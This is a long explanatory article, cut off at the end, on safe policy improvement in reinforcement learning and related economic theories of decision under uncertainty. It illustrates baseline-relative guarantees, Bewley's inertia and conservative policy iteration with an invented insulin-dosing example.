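# Safe policy improvement: changing a policy only when it is guaranteed to do no worse than a baseline

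## The problem: changing a policy without making things worse

Safe policy improvement (SPI) is a family of decision rules and algorithms that replace an existing way of acting, called the baseline, only with one guaranteed to do at least as well. The baseline may be a hospital protocol, a company's stock-ordering rule or a program already in service. The term belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing sequences of actions to collect reward, but economists and statisticians have long studied closely related problems.

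Medicine already follows a rule of this kind. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (Manski, 2026) describes the convention in clinical trials, where researchers start from the hypothesis that an innovation is no better than standard care and recommend it only if the data reject that hypothesis. They accept a 5 percent chance of adopting a treatment that is no better, but a 10 to 20 percent chance of passing over one that is better. Manski objects that the theory of testing doesn't justify this difference, and that the convention ignores how much patients lose from each error.

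### A dosing rule as a policy

After heart surgery, many patients develop high blood glucose, and staff give them insulin. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which is associated with infections and kidney injury, and too much can lower it enough to cause an irregular heartbeat or death. Staff adjust the dose using hospital protocol and their experience, but the results could be better. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which only 15 percent of patients had glucose in the recommended range of 70 to 180 milligrams per deciliter on the first day.

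A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the state is what the staff know about the patient at a given hour (glucose readings, weight, other drugs) and the action is the dose. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model that adds the rest: the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return of a policy, written ρ(π) for a policy π, is the expected value of

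r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the next, and so on.

*Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) puts real records into this form. Its dataset contains 376,310 dosing decisions for 12,209 intensive-care patients. At each glucose measurement, the staff kept the insulin infusion as it was, stopped it or changed its rate. In the paper's experiments, the reward is calculated from the next glucose reading, with heavy penalties for very high and very low values. The baseline policy is what the clinicians did in these records.

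Learning a new policy from such a fixed dataset, without treating anyone, is called offline learning. Desman and colleagues trained 200 models this way and kept the one with the best lower confidence limit on a test set. Its estimated return there was 0.0, against −1.29 for the clinicians. On patients from other hospitals it was −0.63 against −1.02, so the advantage shrank from 1.29 to 0.39. Some shrinkage is to be expected, because the model was selected on the same test set that gave the larger figure. Both figures are estimated from records of clinicians' decisions, and Frost and Harris warn that a policy can look beneficial on past records and still do harm in use. A hospital with such a model and estimates must decide whether to switch to the new policy.

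### Worst cases and paralysis

Suppose the hospital has four options: give no insulin, keep its present rule b, adopt a cautious revision a1, or adopt an aggressive new rule a2. The hospital is unsure how to score the results. Reward functions R1 and R2 put most weight on avoiding high glucose, while R3 severely penalizes every episode of low glucose. Together they form the uncertainty set, which contains all the models, beliefs or reward functions the hospital still considers plausible. The payoffs below are invented for illustration.

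| Option | R1 | R2 | R3 | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline b | 5 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| a1 | 6 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| a2 | 12 | 9 | −10 | −10 |

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst case over the uncertainty set is best. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, writes it as the choice of c that solves

max over c of min over s of w(c, s),

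where w(c, s) is the welfare from action c if s is the true state of affairs. In the table maximin picks inaction, because 0 is the best entry in the last column. The hospital would stop giving insulin, at a cost of 5 or 4 relative to its present practice under two hypotheses, to avoid a loss of 2 under R3.

In some problems, no amount of evidence overcomes this maximin paralysis. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a policy maker who must either keep the status quo or adopt a new policy, with data that only partly reveal the new policy's effect. They prove that ignoring the data and keeping the status quo is maximin optimal whenever the status quo's lowest possible payoff can occur in a situation where the new policy is no better. If the status quo's payoff is known, this condition holds whenever the new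 policy might fail to beat it. In their running example, a country considers a policy that other countries have tried, and the maximin choice is not to adopt it, whatever the other countries found.

Paralysis also takes the form of indifference. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that if both options can turn out arbitrarily badly, typically every decision rule is maximin. For example, if we add a fourth hypothesis, R4, to the dosing table, under which all four options have a payoff of −20, then every row has the same worst payoff and maximin ranks a1 and a2 equally.

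In reinforcement learning, the same tendency produces policies that stay where there is the most data. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) tested a maximin method on a grid of 25 squares where the only reward came from reaching the far corner. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy scored 0.6. The maximin policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the dataset had the most observations and the model had the least error, instead of heading for the far corner.

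### Scoring against the baseline

Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, change what the worst case applies to. Instead of a policy's return, they take the worst case of its difference from the baseline's return:

max over π of min over ξ in Ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ)]

Here π_B is the baseline, Ξ is the uncertainty set, and ξ is one hypothesis in Ξ. In the dosing example, this means subtracting the row for b from every other row.

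| Option | R1 | R2 | R3 | Worst difference from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | −5 | −4 | +2 | −5 |
| Baseline b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| a2 | +7 | +5 | −8 | −8 |

The rule picks a1. Inaction, which maximin preferred, now does badly because it gives up what b achieves under R1 and R2. The rule must subtract payoffs within each column. Comparing a1's worst payoff (−1) with b's best (5) would lead us to reject a1, even though a1 beats b under every hypothesis. The subtraction also cancels losses common to all options. With R4 added, the rule still rejects inaction and a2. It ties a1 with b on the worst difference, even though a1 is better than b in three columns and worse in none.

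The value of this objective is never below 0, because the hospital can always choose b, which differs from itself by 0 under every hypothesis. If no other policy has a worst difference above 0, the hospital keeps b. The chosen policy is therefore guaranteed to do at least as well as b if the uncertainty set contains the truth, but not otherwise.

Minimax regret, the criterion Manski recommends for medical decisions, compares each option with the best one under each hypothesis and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the first table it also selects a1, whose largest shortfall is 6. If a2's payoff under R3 were −5 instead of −10, minimax regret would choose a2, whose largest shortfall would then be 5. The baseline rule would still choose a1, because a2 would be 3 worse than b under R3. A hospital that must answer for any harm relative to present practice would want the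 baseline rule, but one that cares about missed gains as much as about new harm has a reason to prefer minimax regret.

The guarantee is only relative to b, so a harmful baseline can still satisfy it. Suppose the baseline's rewards are −50, −40 and +1 under the three hypotheses, and the only alternative is inaction, with a reward of 0. Inaction is better by 50 and by 40 under the first two hypotheses but worse by 1 under R3. Its worst difference is therefore −1, and the hospital keeps the harmful rule. Economists use the term inertia for a decision maker leaving the status quo only for an alternative that is better under every hypothesis. Even in the original example, a1 has a reward of −1 under R3, which is worse than doing nothing.

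### The guarantee with δ and ζ

The form that most of the reinforcement learning literature uses allows for a small shortfall and a small chance of failure. An SPI method takes a dataset and a baseline π_b and returns a policy π such that

Pr[ρ(π, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ] ≥ 1 − δ

where M* is the true MDP. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) defines ζ as the admissible performance loss and δ as the confidence parameter. With ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the hospital has a guarantee, at the 95 percent level, that the new dosing rule's return is at most 0.02 below that of the present one.

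The meaning of the 95 percent depends on the method. Laroche and colleagues distinguish frequentist bounds, where the probability is over the datasets the hospital might have collected, from Bayesian bounds, where it is over the MDPs that remain plausible given the dataset it did collect. Under a frequentist bound, if the hospital repeatedly collected new records and ran the method on them, at most 5 percent of the runs would return a policy more than ζ worse than the baseline.

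Despite its name, safe policy improvement does not guarantee improvement. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that ζ is slack, so a policy can satisfy the condition without improving on the baseline. A program that always returns the baseline satisfies it even with δ and ζ both at zero. A useful evaluation therefore has to count gains as well as mistakes. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports both the probability of returning a policy worse than the baseline (the mistake rate) and the probability of returning a strictly better one (the improvement rate). Over more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, its method kept the mistake rate at or below 0.05.

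Certainty also takes a lot of data. Laroche and colleagues calculate how many observations of every state-action pair (one state together with one action) are enough for the guarantee when a program simply optimizes within the model estimated from the data. For their grid, which has 25 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, setting ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 makes this number about 8 million for each of the 100 pairs. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and much of the later work tries to reduce the amount of data needed.

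### Three things that may be uncertain

A hospital may not know, for example, how far glucose falls after two extra units of insulin in a patient with kidney failure. In an MDP, this is uncertainty about the transition probabilities. Petrik and colleagues build their uncertainty set by letting the probabilities for each state-action pair deviate from their estimates by an amount that shrinks with more observations.

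Limited data may also leave it unclear how good a policy is. One can estimate a policy's return directly from the records, without modeling the patient, and the uncertainty then comes from sampling error. More records reduce that error, but they do not remove every uncertainty about returns or responses. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) separates statistical imprecision, which vanishes as the sample grows, from identification problems, which do not. Its simplest example is missing outcomes. If a hospital records outcomes for 80 percent of patients and 90 percent of those do well, the share of all patients who do well lies between 72 and 92 percent. A larger sample with the same share of outcomes missing would not narrow that range.

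Finally, the hospital may be unsure what the reward should be. The candidates in the Insulin4RL dataset include the next glucose reading and survival at 1, 3, 7, 14 and 28 days. The policy that does best on glucose may not do best on survival, and more dosing records cannot settle which the hospital should pursue.

Most SPI methods were designed to handle uncertainty about how the world responds and about a policy's return. Petrik and colleagues assume that the true reward is known. Laroche and colleagues let the reward vary, but only within the estimation error of the rewards recorded in the dataset. Most of the guarantees also concern small problems. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) observe in *Deep SPI* that they largely apply to offline, tabular learning, where a program can list every state in a table. The baseline-relative objective works for any kind of hypothesis, including hypotheses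 about the reward, as the dosing example with its three reward functions shows. But a reward that is only a proxy for what the designer wants raises additional difficulties.

### Occupancy measure and density ratio

Many SPI bounds depend on how far the new policy's behavior departs from the baseline's, and two quantities describe this. The occupancy measure is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state-action pair:

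d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

A patient's glucose is either high or in range, and it starts high. Each hour that it is high, the staff either hold the dose, which leaves glucose high, or raise the dose, which brings glucose into range from the next hour onward. The baseline raises the dose with probability 1/4 in each high hour, and the new policy does so with probability 3/4. Under the baseline, the probability that glucose is still high after t hours is (3/4)ᵗ, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.8, the share of discounted time in the high state is 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.5. Under the new policy, the share is 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.25.

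| State and action | Baseline occupancy | New policy's occupancy | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, hold | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.17 |
| High, raise | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 1.5 |
| In range, hold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The occupancy measure determines the return. With a reward of 1 for each hour in range and 0 otherwise, the return is the in-range share divided by 1 − γ, which is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for the baseline and 0.75 / 0.2 = 3.75 for the new policy.

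The density ratio, in the last column, is how many times as likely an outcome is under the new policy as under the baseline. An analyst can use it to estimate the new policy's return from the baseline's records, counting each in-range hour 1.5 times and each hour of holding at high glucose 0.17 times. The ratio can also be computed for a single decision. Given high glucose, the new policy is 3 times as likely as the baseline to raise the dose. The ratios for a sequence of decisions are multiplied together, so the product can become very large over a long hospital stay, and a few records then dominate the estimate. If the baseline never raises the dose, the ratio's denominator is zero. The records then contain no example of what a raise does, so reweighting them cannot show its effect.

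## From 1986: the status quo as the default in economic theories of uncertainty

Economists had a version of the baseline rule well before reinforcement learning researchers did. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley (1986) proposed a theory in which people keep what they have unless they prefer an alternative. "Knightian" refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A hospital that cannot say how likely a new dosing rule is to help faces uncertainty in this sense.

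### Bewley's rule

The standard theory describes a person by a utility function u and a single prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. The person chooses the option with the highest expected utility. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Bewley drops this axiom. The person's beliefs then form a set C of priors, and the person prefers option f to option g if and only if

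E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)] for every prior p in C

where E_p is the expected value under p. This is the unanimity rule. When the priors disagree, the person has no preference, which is different from being indifferent. An indifferent person would take f if someone added a dollar to it. If the priors disagree by enough, the extra dollar settles nothing.

The person still has to do something, so Bewley adds the assumption of inertia, under which the person accepts an alternative to the status quo only if they prefer it. The central problem in the journal version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), is to state this assumption precisely and defend it as rational.

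The unanimity condition requires the smallest value of E_p[u(f) − u(g)] over C to be above zero. This value is a worst-case difference, like the objective used to choose a1 over the baseline b in the dosing example. Bewley's rule uses only the sign of this value, so it can reject an alternative but does not rank two alternatives that both beat the status quo.

Applied to the dosing options, the rule takes R1, R2 and R3 as the possible states. The cautious revision a1 is better than b by 1 in every state, so its expected advantage is 1 whatever the probabilities, and the hospital adopts it. The aggressive rule a2 is better than b by 7 under R1 and by 5 under R2, but worse by 8 under R3. The hospital also prefers a2 to b if every prior in C gives R3 a probability below 5/13, or about 38 percent, but not if C contains a prior that gives R3 probability 1. When C contains every possible prior,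 the rule requires the new option to be better in each state separately.

R1 to R3 are reward functions, so they resemble different utilities more than different states of the world. Unanimity can also be required across utilities. *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva, 2008) describes a model by Masatlioglu and Ok in which a person leaves the status quo only for an option that is better on every one of several utility functions. The utilities don't need a common scale. To average R1 and R3 under a prior, the hospital must decide how much a unit of one is worth in units of the other. It can check that a1 beats b in each column without deciding this, and multiplying every payoff under R3 by 100 would not change the answer.

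### A fourth hypothesis

Adding a hypothesis under which all four options scored −20 left every comparison with b unchanged, but a hypothesis that scores the options differently can change those comparisons. From here on, R4 is a reward function that also counts the blood samples each rule requires. Suppose that under R4 inaction scores 0, b scores 3, a1 scores 2 and a2 scores 3. The differences from b are then −3 for inaction, −1 for a1 and 0 for a2.

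| Option | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Worst difference from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | −5 | −4 | +2 | −3 | −5 |
| Baseline b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| a2 | +7 | +5 | −8 | 0 | −8 |

No option beats b under all four hypotheses, so the hospital keeps b. It passes up a gain of 1 under three hypotheses to avoid a loss of 1 under the fourth. Maximin still chooses inaction, whose worst payoff is 0. Unanimity keeps the hospital from stopping insulin, but it also rules out every other change, so the hospital is stuck at the baseline instead of at inaction.

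With a narrower set of priors, the hospital could leave b. If p is the probability of R4, the expected advantage of a1 over b is 1 − 2p, so the hospital adopts a1 if p is below 1/2 under every prior in its set. One prior with p above 1/2 is enough to keep b. The choice of the set matters as much as the rule, because enlarging the set can remove acceptable alternatives but never add one, and anyone who wants to block a change needs only one hypothesis under which the change does worse.

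Statistics offers one way to constrain that choice. Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference*, argues that some standard uses of classical inference are Knightian in spirit, and connects confidence regions with the theory's vague beliefs. If the hospital builds its set from a confidence region, more records will usually shrink the set and allow more changes. But records cannot rule out R4, because R4 concerns what the reward should be.

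### Inertia is an extra assumption

Someone can accept the unanimity rule and reject inertia. The rule does not rank b against inaction, since b is better under three hypotheses and worse under R3, so it does not require the hospital to keep b.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) completes the ranking with maximin instead. It gives the decision maker two preference relations. A choice is objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the decision maker that it is wrong. Under the paper's axioms, one set of priors generates both relations. The objective relation is Bewley's unanimity, and the subjective one ranks options by their lowest expected utility. The two never conflict, because an option that is better under every prior also has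 a higher minimum. In the dosing example with four hypotheses, the objective relation does not rank inaction against b, but the subjective relation favors inaction.

The same paper compares the two relations with criminal and civil law. A criminal court convicts only if it can prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and otherwise defaults to "not guilty". A civil court has no obvious default and must decide for one side, perhaps on weaker grounds. Inertia resembles the criminal model, with the baseline as the default. Criminal courts default to acquittal because they regard convicting an innocent person as a worse error than acquitting a guilty one. To defend inertia, a hospital needs a similar reason to treat a harmful change as worse than a harmful failure to change. Manski objects to this asymmetry in clinical trials.

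Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, lets the stakes affect whether a person has a preference between two options. Suppose someone has drawn 15 balls from an urn, replacing each one, and 9 were black. One bet pays $15 if the next ball is black and loses $10 if it is white. A second bet multiplies both amounts by 100,000. Either bet has a positive expected value if the proportion of black balls is above 0.4. If the proportion were exactly 0.4, the probability of drawing 9 or more black balls would be about 9.5 percent, so a one-sided test rejects 0.4 at the 10 percent level but not at the 5 percent level. Hill thinks it reasonable to take the small bet on this evidence and to have no settled view about the large one. Bewley's theory does not allow this for a person who values money linearly, because multiplying the stakes never changes the sign of a bet's expected value.

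In Hill's model the set of priors grows with the stakes. When those priors disagree, a person can use only the beliefs held with enough confidence for the decision, like a government that bases climate policy on scientific certainties alone. Or they can use every belief, however weak, like an entrepreneur who follows a hunch. A hospital makes a similar choice when it sets δ, the allowed probability that its guarantee fails. With δ at 0.10 it would adopt changes that it would refuse at 0.05, and Hill's argument gives it a reason to use 0.05 where an error could kill.

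### Variations on unanimity

Ortoleva reaches Bewley's structure from the opposite direction, assuming a bias toward the status quo where Bewley assumes incomplete preferences and inertia. Ortoleva starts with a complete preference relation for each possible status quo and one for when there is none. Under the main axiom, a person who prefers f to g when neither is the status quo strictly prefers f once it becomes the status quo. Under another, the status quo does not affect the ranking of two options that are both preferred to it. For example, a status quo of eating pet food should not affect someone's choice between a French and an Italian restaurant.

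With some standard conditions added, these axioms are equivalent to a model in which the person has one utility function and a set of priors, and leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every prior. If several options qualify, the person ranks them by combining each option's expected utilities under the different priors into one score. Bewley's theory can leave such options unranked. Suppose a third revision, a3, beats b by 3, 2 and 0.5 under R1 to R3, while a1 beats b by 1 under each. Unanimity does not rank a3 against a1. The worst-difference objective picks a1, while an equal weighting picks a3.

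In a stricter version, Ortoleva's decision maker has two sets of priors, one inside the other. The person leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every prior in the larger set, and makes all other choices by maximin over the smaller set. A person with a status quo thus behaves as if they knew less about the world than the same person without one. An organization could defend this more easily by appealing to its responsibility for changes than to evidence, since adopting a protocol does not make the alternatives more uncertain.

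*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2022) proposes a "twofold" model, stricter than Bewley's, in which a person accepts f in place of g only if the lowest expected utility of f is above the highest expected utility of g. In the dosing example, the hospital compares a1's worst payoff with b's best, so it keeps b even without R4. The model is meant to describe people who know the range of results an option can have but cannot work out the result in each state, like a physician who knows how a drug usually works but not the biology behind it. Echenique and colleagues prove that such preferences always respect state-by-state dominance only when they reduce to expected utility with a single prior. An analyst who adopts a new policy only if its confidence interval lies entirely above the old policy's makes the same kind of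 comparison, and will also miss improvements that a direct estimate of the difference would detect.

Unanimity can also be relaxed. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study "generalized Bewley preferences", which use a collection of sets of priors. Option f is at least as good as g if

max over sets P of min over p in P of (E_p[u(f)] − E_p[u(g)]) ≥ 0

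Each set can be read as the view of one expert. If one expert takes only R1 to R3 seriously and another takes all four seriously, a1 counts as at least as good as b, because the first expert finds it better under each of R1 to R3. With a single expert, the formula gives Bewley's rule. With many experts who each have only one prior, it gives what economists call justifiable preferences, where one favorable prior is enough.

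Bewley's preferences are transitive but leave some options unranked, while justifiable preferences rank every pair of options but can be intransitive. Nakamura and Yanagita show that requiring completeness corresponds to combining the experts' verdicts in a way that makes it easier to declare one option at least as good as another, while requiring a weakened form of transitivity corresponds to a way that makes it harder. An organization that wants fewer deadlocks than Bewley's rule produces risks making inconsistent sequences of decisions.

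### Insurance markets

Maximin and inertia, which can both look like caution, can lead to opposite results in a market. Dana and Riedel (2012), in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, model two people whose incomes change by equal and opposite amounts, so they could remove every fluctuation by trading. Each income is the sum of two random walks, one risky and one uncertain. Both people know the distribution of the risky walk. For the uncertain walk, they know only that the average step lies between −κ and κ, so κ measures their uncertainty.

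If both people use maximin, they insure fully in every equilibrium, because each judges the uncertain part by its worst possible average and so prefers not to hold it. If they have Bewley's preferences, they still insure the risky part fully, but the result for the uncertain part depends on κ. Full insurance is an equilibrium with inertia exactly when κ is at most 1. When κ is at least 1, there is an equilibrium in which they do not trade the uncertain part.

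The threshold follows from a short calculation. The utility of income c in a period is −e^(−c), apart from discounting, so a fully insured person with c = 0 gets −1. Inertia requires this to be better than the original income under every prior, including the most optimistic one, in which the uncertain part rises by κ per step on average. Under that prior, the expected utility of keeping the original income at date t is

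−e^(t/2) × e^((1/2 − κ)t) = −e^((1 − κ)t)

where the first factor comes from the risky part and the second from the uncertain part. At t = 1 this is about −1.65 for κ = 0.5, so insurance is better. For κ = 1.5 it is about −0.61, so keeping the income is better. One optimistic prior is enough to block the trade, just as R4 was enough to block a1.

The freeze happens only when there is a lot of uncertainty. The steps have a standard deviation of 1, so at the threshold the average step could be as much as one standard deviation above or below zero. With less uncertainty, full insurance is still an equilibrium, though inertia allows infinitely many others near it.

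To prove that equilibria with inertia exist, Dana and Riedel introduce a utility "anchored" at what the person already owns, ω:

V(x) = min over Q in the set of priors of E_Q[U(x) − U(ω)]

This is the baseline-relative objective again, with the endowment as the baseline. Every equilibrium among people with anchored utilities is an equilibrium with inertia. Ranking options by their worst-case difference from the baseline is thus one way to make Bewley's incomplete ranking complete while keeping the status quo as the fallback.

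### Is the status quo arbitrary?

In the dosing example, if R1 to R4 are all possible, the hospital would keep whichever of the four options it already uses. If it used a2, it would not switch to b, which is worse by 7 and 5 under R1 and R2. If it gave no insulin, it would not start, since every dosing rule has a negative payoff under R3. Two hospitals with the same evidence and values could therefore follow opposite practices indefinitely, and both would be consistent with the rule.

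This matters most where the baseline depends on framing. A company can describe its current practice as the ordering rule in its software, or as what its managers do after overriding the software, and the two descriptions may lead to different decisions about the same proposal. A partial defense is that a baseline often contains information, because someone chose it and the records show how it performed. Gilboa and Wang (2017) model inertia along these lines, with a decision maker who has a set of theories, one of which is that the current choice is the best. The decision maker keeps that choice as long as this theory fits the past cases better than any rival, as judged by maximum likelihood, so enough contrary evidence will displace the status quo. This defense supports a protocol that has been in use for years, but gives little support to a default that somebody set last week without much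 thought.

Chambers and Melkonyan (2018), in *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets*, treat the status quo as a choice. In their model, people first choose a feasible plan and can then trade. Two farmers with the same land, technology and preferences may prepare differently for drought, one by building irrigation and the other not, with neither preferring the other's plan. They can then gain by trading, even though they started out identical. In models with fixed endowments, incomplete preferences often prevent such trade. The result suggests that some of this lack of trade comes from treating the status quo as given. The choice of starting point is still arbitrary, though, since there may be a continuum of reasonable ones.

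### Sequences of choices

A second worry about incomplete preferences is that a person who cannot rank A against B might swap one for the other, then make another harmless-looking swap, and end up with something worse than A in every respect. Suppose protocol A scores 1 under one hypothesis and 3 under another, B scores 3 and 0, and C scores 0 and 2. A hospital that switches whenever some hypothesis favors switching can go from A to B, because B scores higher under the first hypothesis, and then from B to C, because C scores higher under the second. But C is worse than A under both.

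Inertia blocks the first step, because B is worse than A under the second hypothesis. More generally, if every accepted move is an improvement under every prior in a fixed set, the last option is better than the first under all of those priors. Chambers and Melkonyan cite a 2005 result by the economist Michael Mandler that in simple settings people who maintain the status quo in this way do not end up with dominated outcomes. This is probably the best argument that inertia is a rational policy and not just a habit.

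The argument has two limits. First, it requires the set of hypotheses to stay the same. If the hospital considers only the first hypothesis this year and only the second next year, it will move from A to B and then to C, because each move is an improvement under the only hypothesis considered that year. Second, the argument covers only the moves that the hospital accepts. Suppose that one change to a protocol gains 3 under the first hypothesis and loses 1 under the second, that another change does the reverse, and that their effects add. A committee that considers them one at a time rejects both, although together they would gain 2 under either hypothesis. Inertia protects the hospital from decline, but whether the hospital finds improvements depends on how it bundles the proposals.

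### Laboratory evidence

Experiments can show whether people behave as Bewley's theory describes, but not whether they should. The theory makes two separable predictions, that people cannot rank some options when the probabilities are unknown and that in those cases they keep what they have.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, tested the first. Participants made 21 choices between two urns of 100 red and black balls, and drawing a ball of their chosen color would win them €15. The first urn's composition was known and went from all red to all black in steps of 5 balls. The second urn's composition was unknown and stayed the same. Participants could also let a fair random device choose the urn for them. Someone with a single estimate of their chance of winning with the unknown urn should use the device at most once, when the known urn offers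 that same chance. Someone whose estimates range from 0.33 to 0.47 might use it when the known urn's chance is 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45.

After the researchers excluded participants who had made plainly inferior choices, 48 percent of the remaining 35 used the random device at least twice. When a sure payment of €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, 90 percent of a different group used the device at most once, so carelessness and loosely defined indifference do not explain the first result. In a third experiment, raising the prize on the unknown urn led participants to use the device at higher known odds, as the theory predicts. The samples are small, but the control is good. The results are evidence only of incomplete preferences, because the random device was not a status quo.

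In *Ambiguity Seeking as a Result of the Status Quo Bias*, Roca, Hogarth and Maule offered 180 students a choice between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and an urn with unknown proportions. Most of the control group preferred the known urn. Students who already held a ticket for the unknown urn were significantly more likely to stay with it, and those who had also picked their color beforehand were more likely still. The payoffs were imaginary, but the effect recurred in a second experiment with real money. A maximin chooser would give up the ticket for the known odds, whereas Bewley's chooser would keep it if some priors favored the unknown urn. The result also bears on the charge of arbitrariness, since a ticket the experimenter had just handed over was enough to create a status quo.

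*The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* (Maltz and Romagnoli, 2015) reports the results least favorable to Bewley. In the experiment, 143 students chose between a gamble that paid $10 or $4 and a series of alternatives. Later they were given that gamble and decided whether to keep it or switch to each of the same alternatives. The researchers varied whether each gamble had known or unknown odds. The table gives the increase in the probability of choosing the original gamble once the students owned it.

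| Gamble owned | Alternative | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Known odds | Known odds | 4 (not significant) |
| Known odds | Unknown odds | 12 |
| Unknown odds | Known odds | 10 |
| Unknown odds | Unknown odds | 1 (not significant) |

Bewley's theory correctly predicts no inertia when all the odds are known. It predicts inertia in the other three cases, but there was none in the last of them. Maltz and Romagnoli suggest that the bias may depend on how dissimilar the options are. Even where the bias appeared, people required an average premium of only 5 or 6 percent of the expected payoff to switch.

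Regret aversion, the dislike of learning that a switch was a mistake, may also contribute to inertia. Sautua (2016), in *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?*, had participants choose between two real gambles, one of them the status quo, under conditions designed to separate regret aversion from indecision caused by unknown odds. Inertia was large, and the two causes were equally important. Bewley's theory accounts only for the indecision. Regret aversion could keep people with the status quo even when they know all the odds, the case where Maltz and Romagnoli found no significant effect.

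## From 2002: bounds that keep each small policy change an improvement

The economists' rules apply to an alternative that someone has already proposed, whereas a reinforcement learning program has to produce its own. It runs its current policy, estimates which actions would have done better, changes the policy and repeats, often hundreds of times. In each round, the baseline is the current policy. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large each change can be without lowering the return.

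### The performance difference lemma

The advantage A_π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a once in state s and then following π, minus the expected return from following π throughout. Averaged over π's own actions, it is zero in every state. Kakade and Langford prove that for any two policies

ρ(π′) − ρ(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the sum over s and a of d_π′(s, a) A_π(s, a)

where d_π′ is the occupancy measure of the new policy. The proof adds and subtracts π's expected return at each state that π′ visits, and the terms regroup into advantages.

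In the earlier glucose example, γ is 0.8 and the baseline raises the dose in a quarter of the hours with high glucose. Its expected return is 2.5 from the high state and 5 from the in-range state. When glucose is high, raising the dose has an advantage of 0.8 × 5 − 2.5 = 1.5, and holding it has an advantage of 0.8 × 2.5 − 2.5 = −0.5. A policy that raises the dose in three quarters of those hours spends 0.1875 of its discounted time raising the dose at high glucose and 0.0625 holding it, so the lemma gives a gain of (0.1875 × 1.5 − 0.0625 × 0.5) / 0.2 = 1.25. This equals the difference between the two policies' returns, 3.75 and 2.5.

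The difficulty is that d_π′ describes a policy that nobody has run yet. A program can replace it with the states that the current policy visits, which gives the surrogate:

L_π(π′) = ρ(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × the sum over s of d_π(s) × the sum over a of π′(a|s) A_π(s, a)

In the example, the surrogate is 5.0, although no policy can achieve more than 4. The surrogate is too high because the new policy brings glucose into range sooner, which leaves fewer hours of high glucose in which it can improve on the old policy.

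### Why a greedy update can lower the return

A greedy update switches every state to the action that looks best. If the program knows the advantages exactly, this is safe, because no term in the lemma is negative. With estimated advantages, some states will get the wrong action. Kakade and Langford cite a result that if the estimated values are wrong by up to e, the greedy policy can be worse by up to 2γe/(1 − γ), which is 198e when γ is 0.99.

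Suppose a patient's glucose is in range and the baseline gives a standard dose, which keeps it there and earns 1 per hour, for a return of 5. An aggressive dose earns 2 immediately but makes glucose low in the next hour. Giving sugar then brings it back into range, while doing nothing leaves it low, and both earn 0 for that hour. The baseline would give sugar, but it never causes low glucose, so the program has no data on either choice in that state and wrongly estimates that doing nothing is better.

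The aggressive dose has an advantage of +0.2, because the advantage is calculated as if the baseline takes over afterwards and gives sugar. Doing nothing at low glucose has an advantage of −0.8, but that state has no weight in the surrogate. The surrogate for the greedy policy is therefore 6. The policy's actual return is 2, because it gives one aggressive dose and then leaves the patient with low glucose indefinitely.

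Kakade and Langford's remedy, conservative policy iteration, moves only part of the way:

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′

At each decision the program follows π′ with probability α and π otherwise.

| α | Surrogate | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.06 |
| 0.25 | 5.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |

The surrogate gain is α and the error is 4α², so a small enough step is always an improvement here. The reason is general. The states that the mixture visits differ from π's only after it has used an action from π′, and the probability that it has done so before step t is 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, which is close to zero when α is small. Kakade and Langford's bound is

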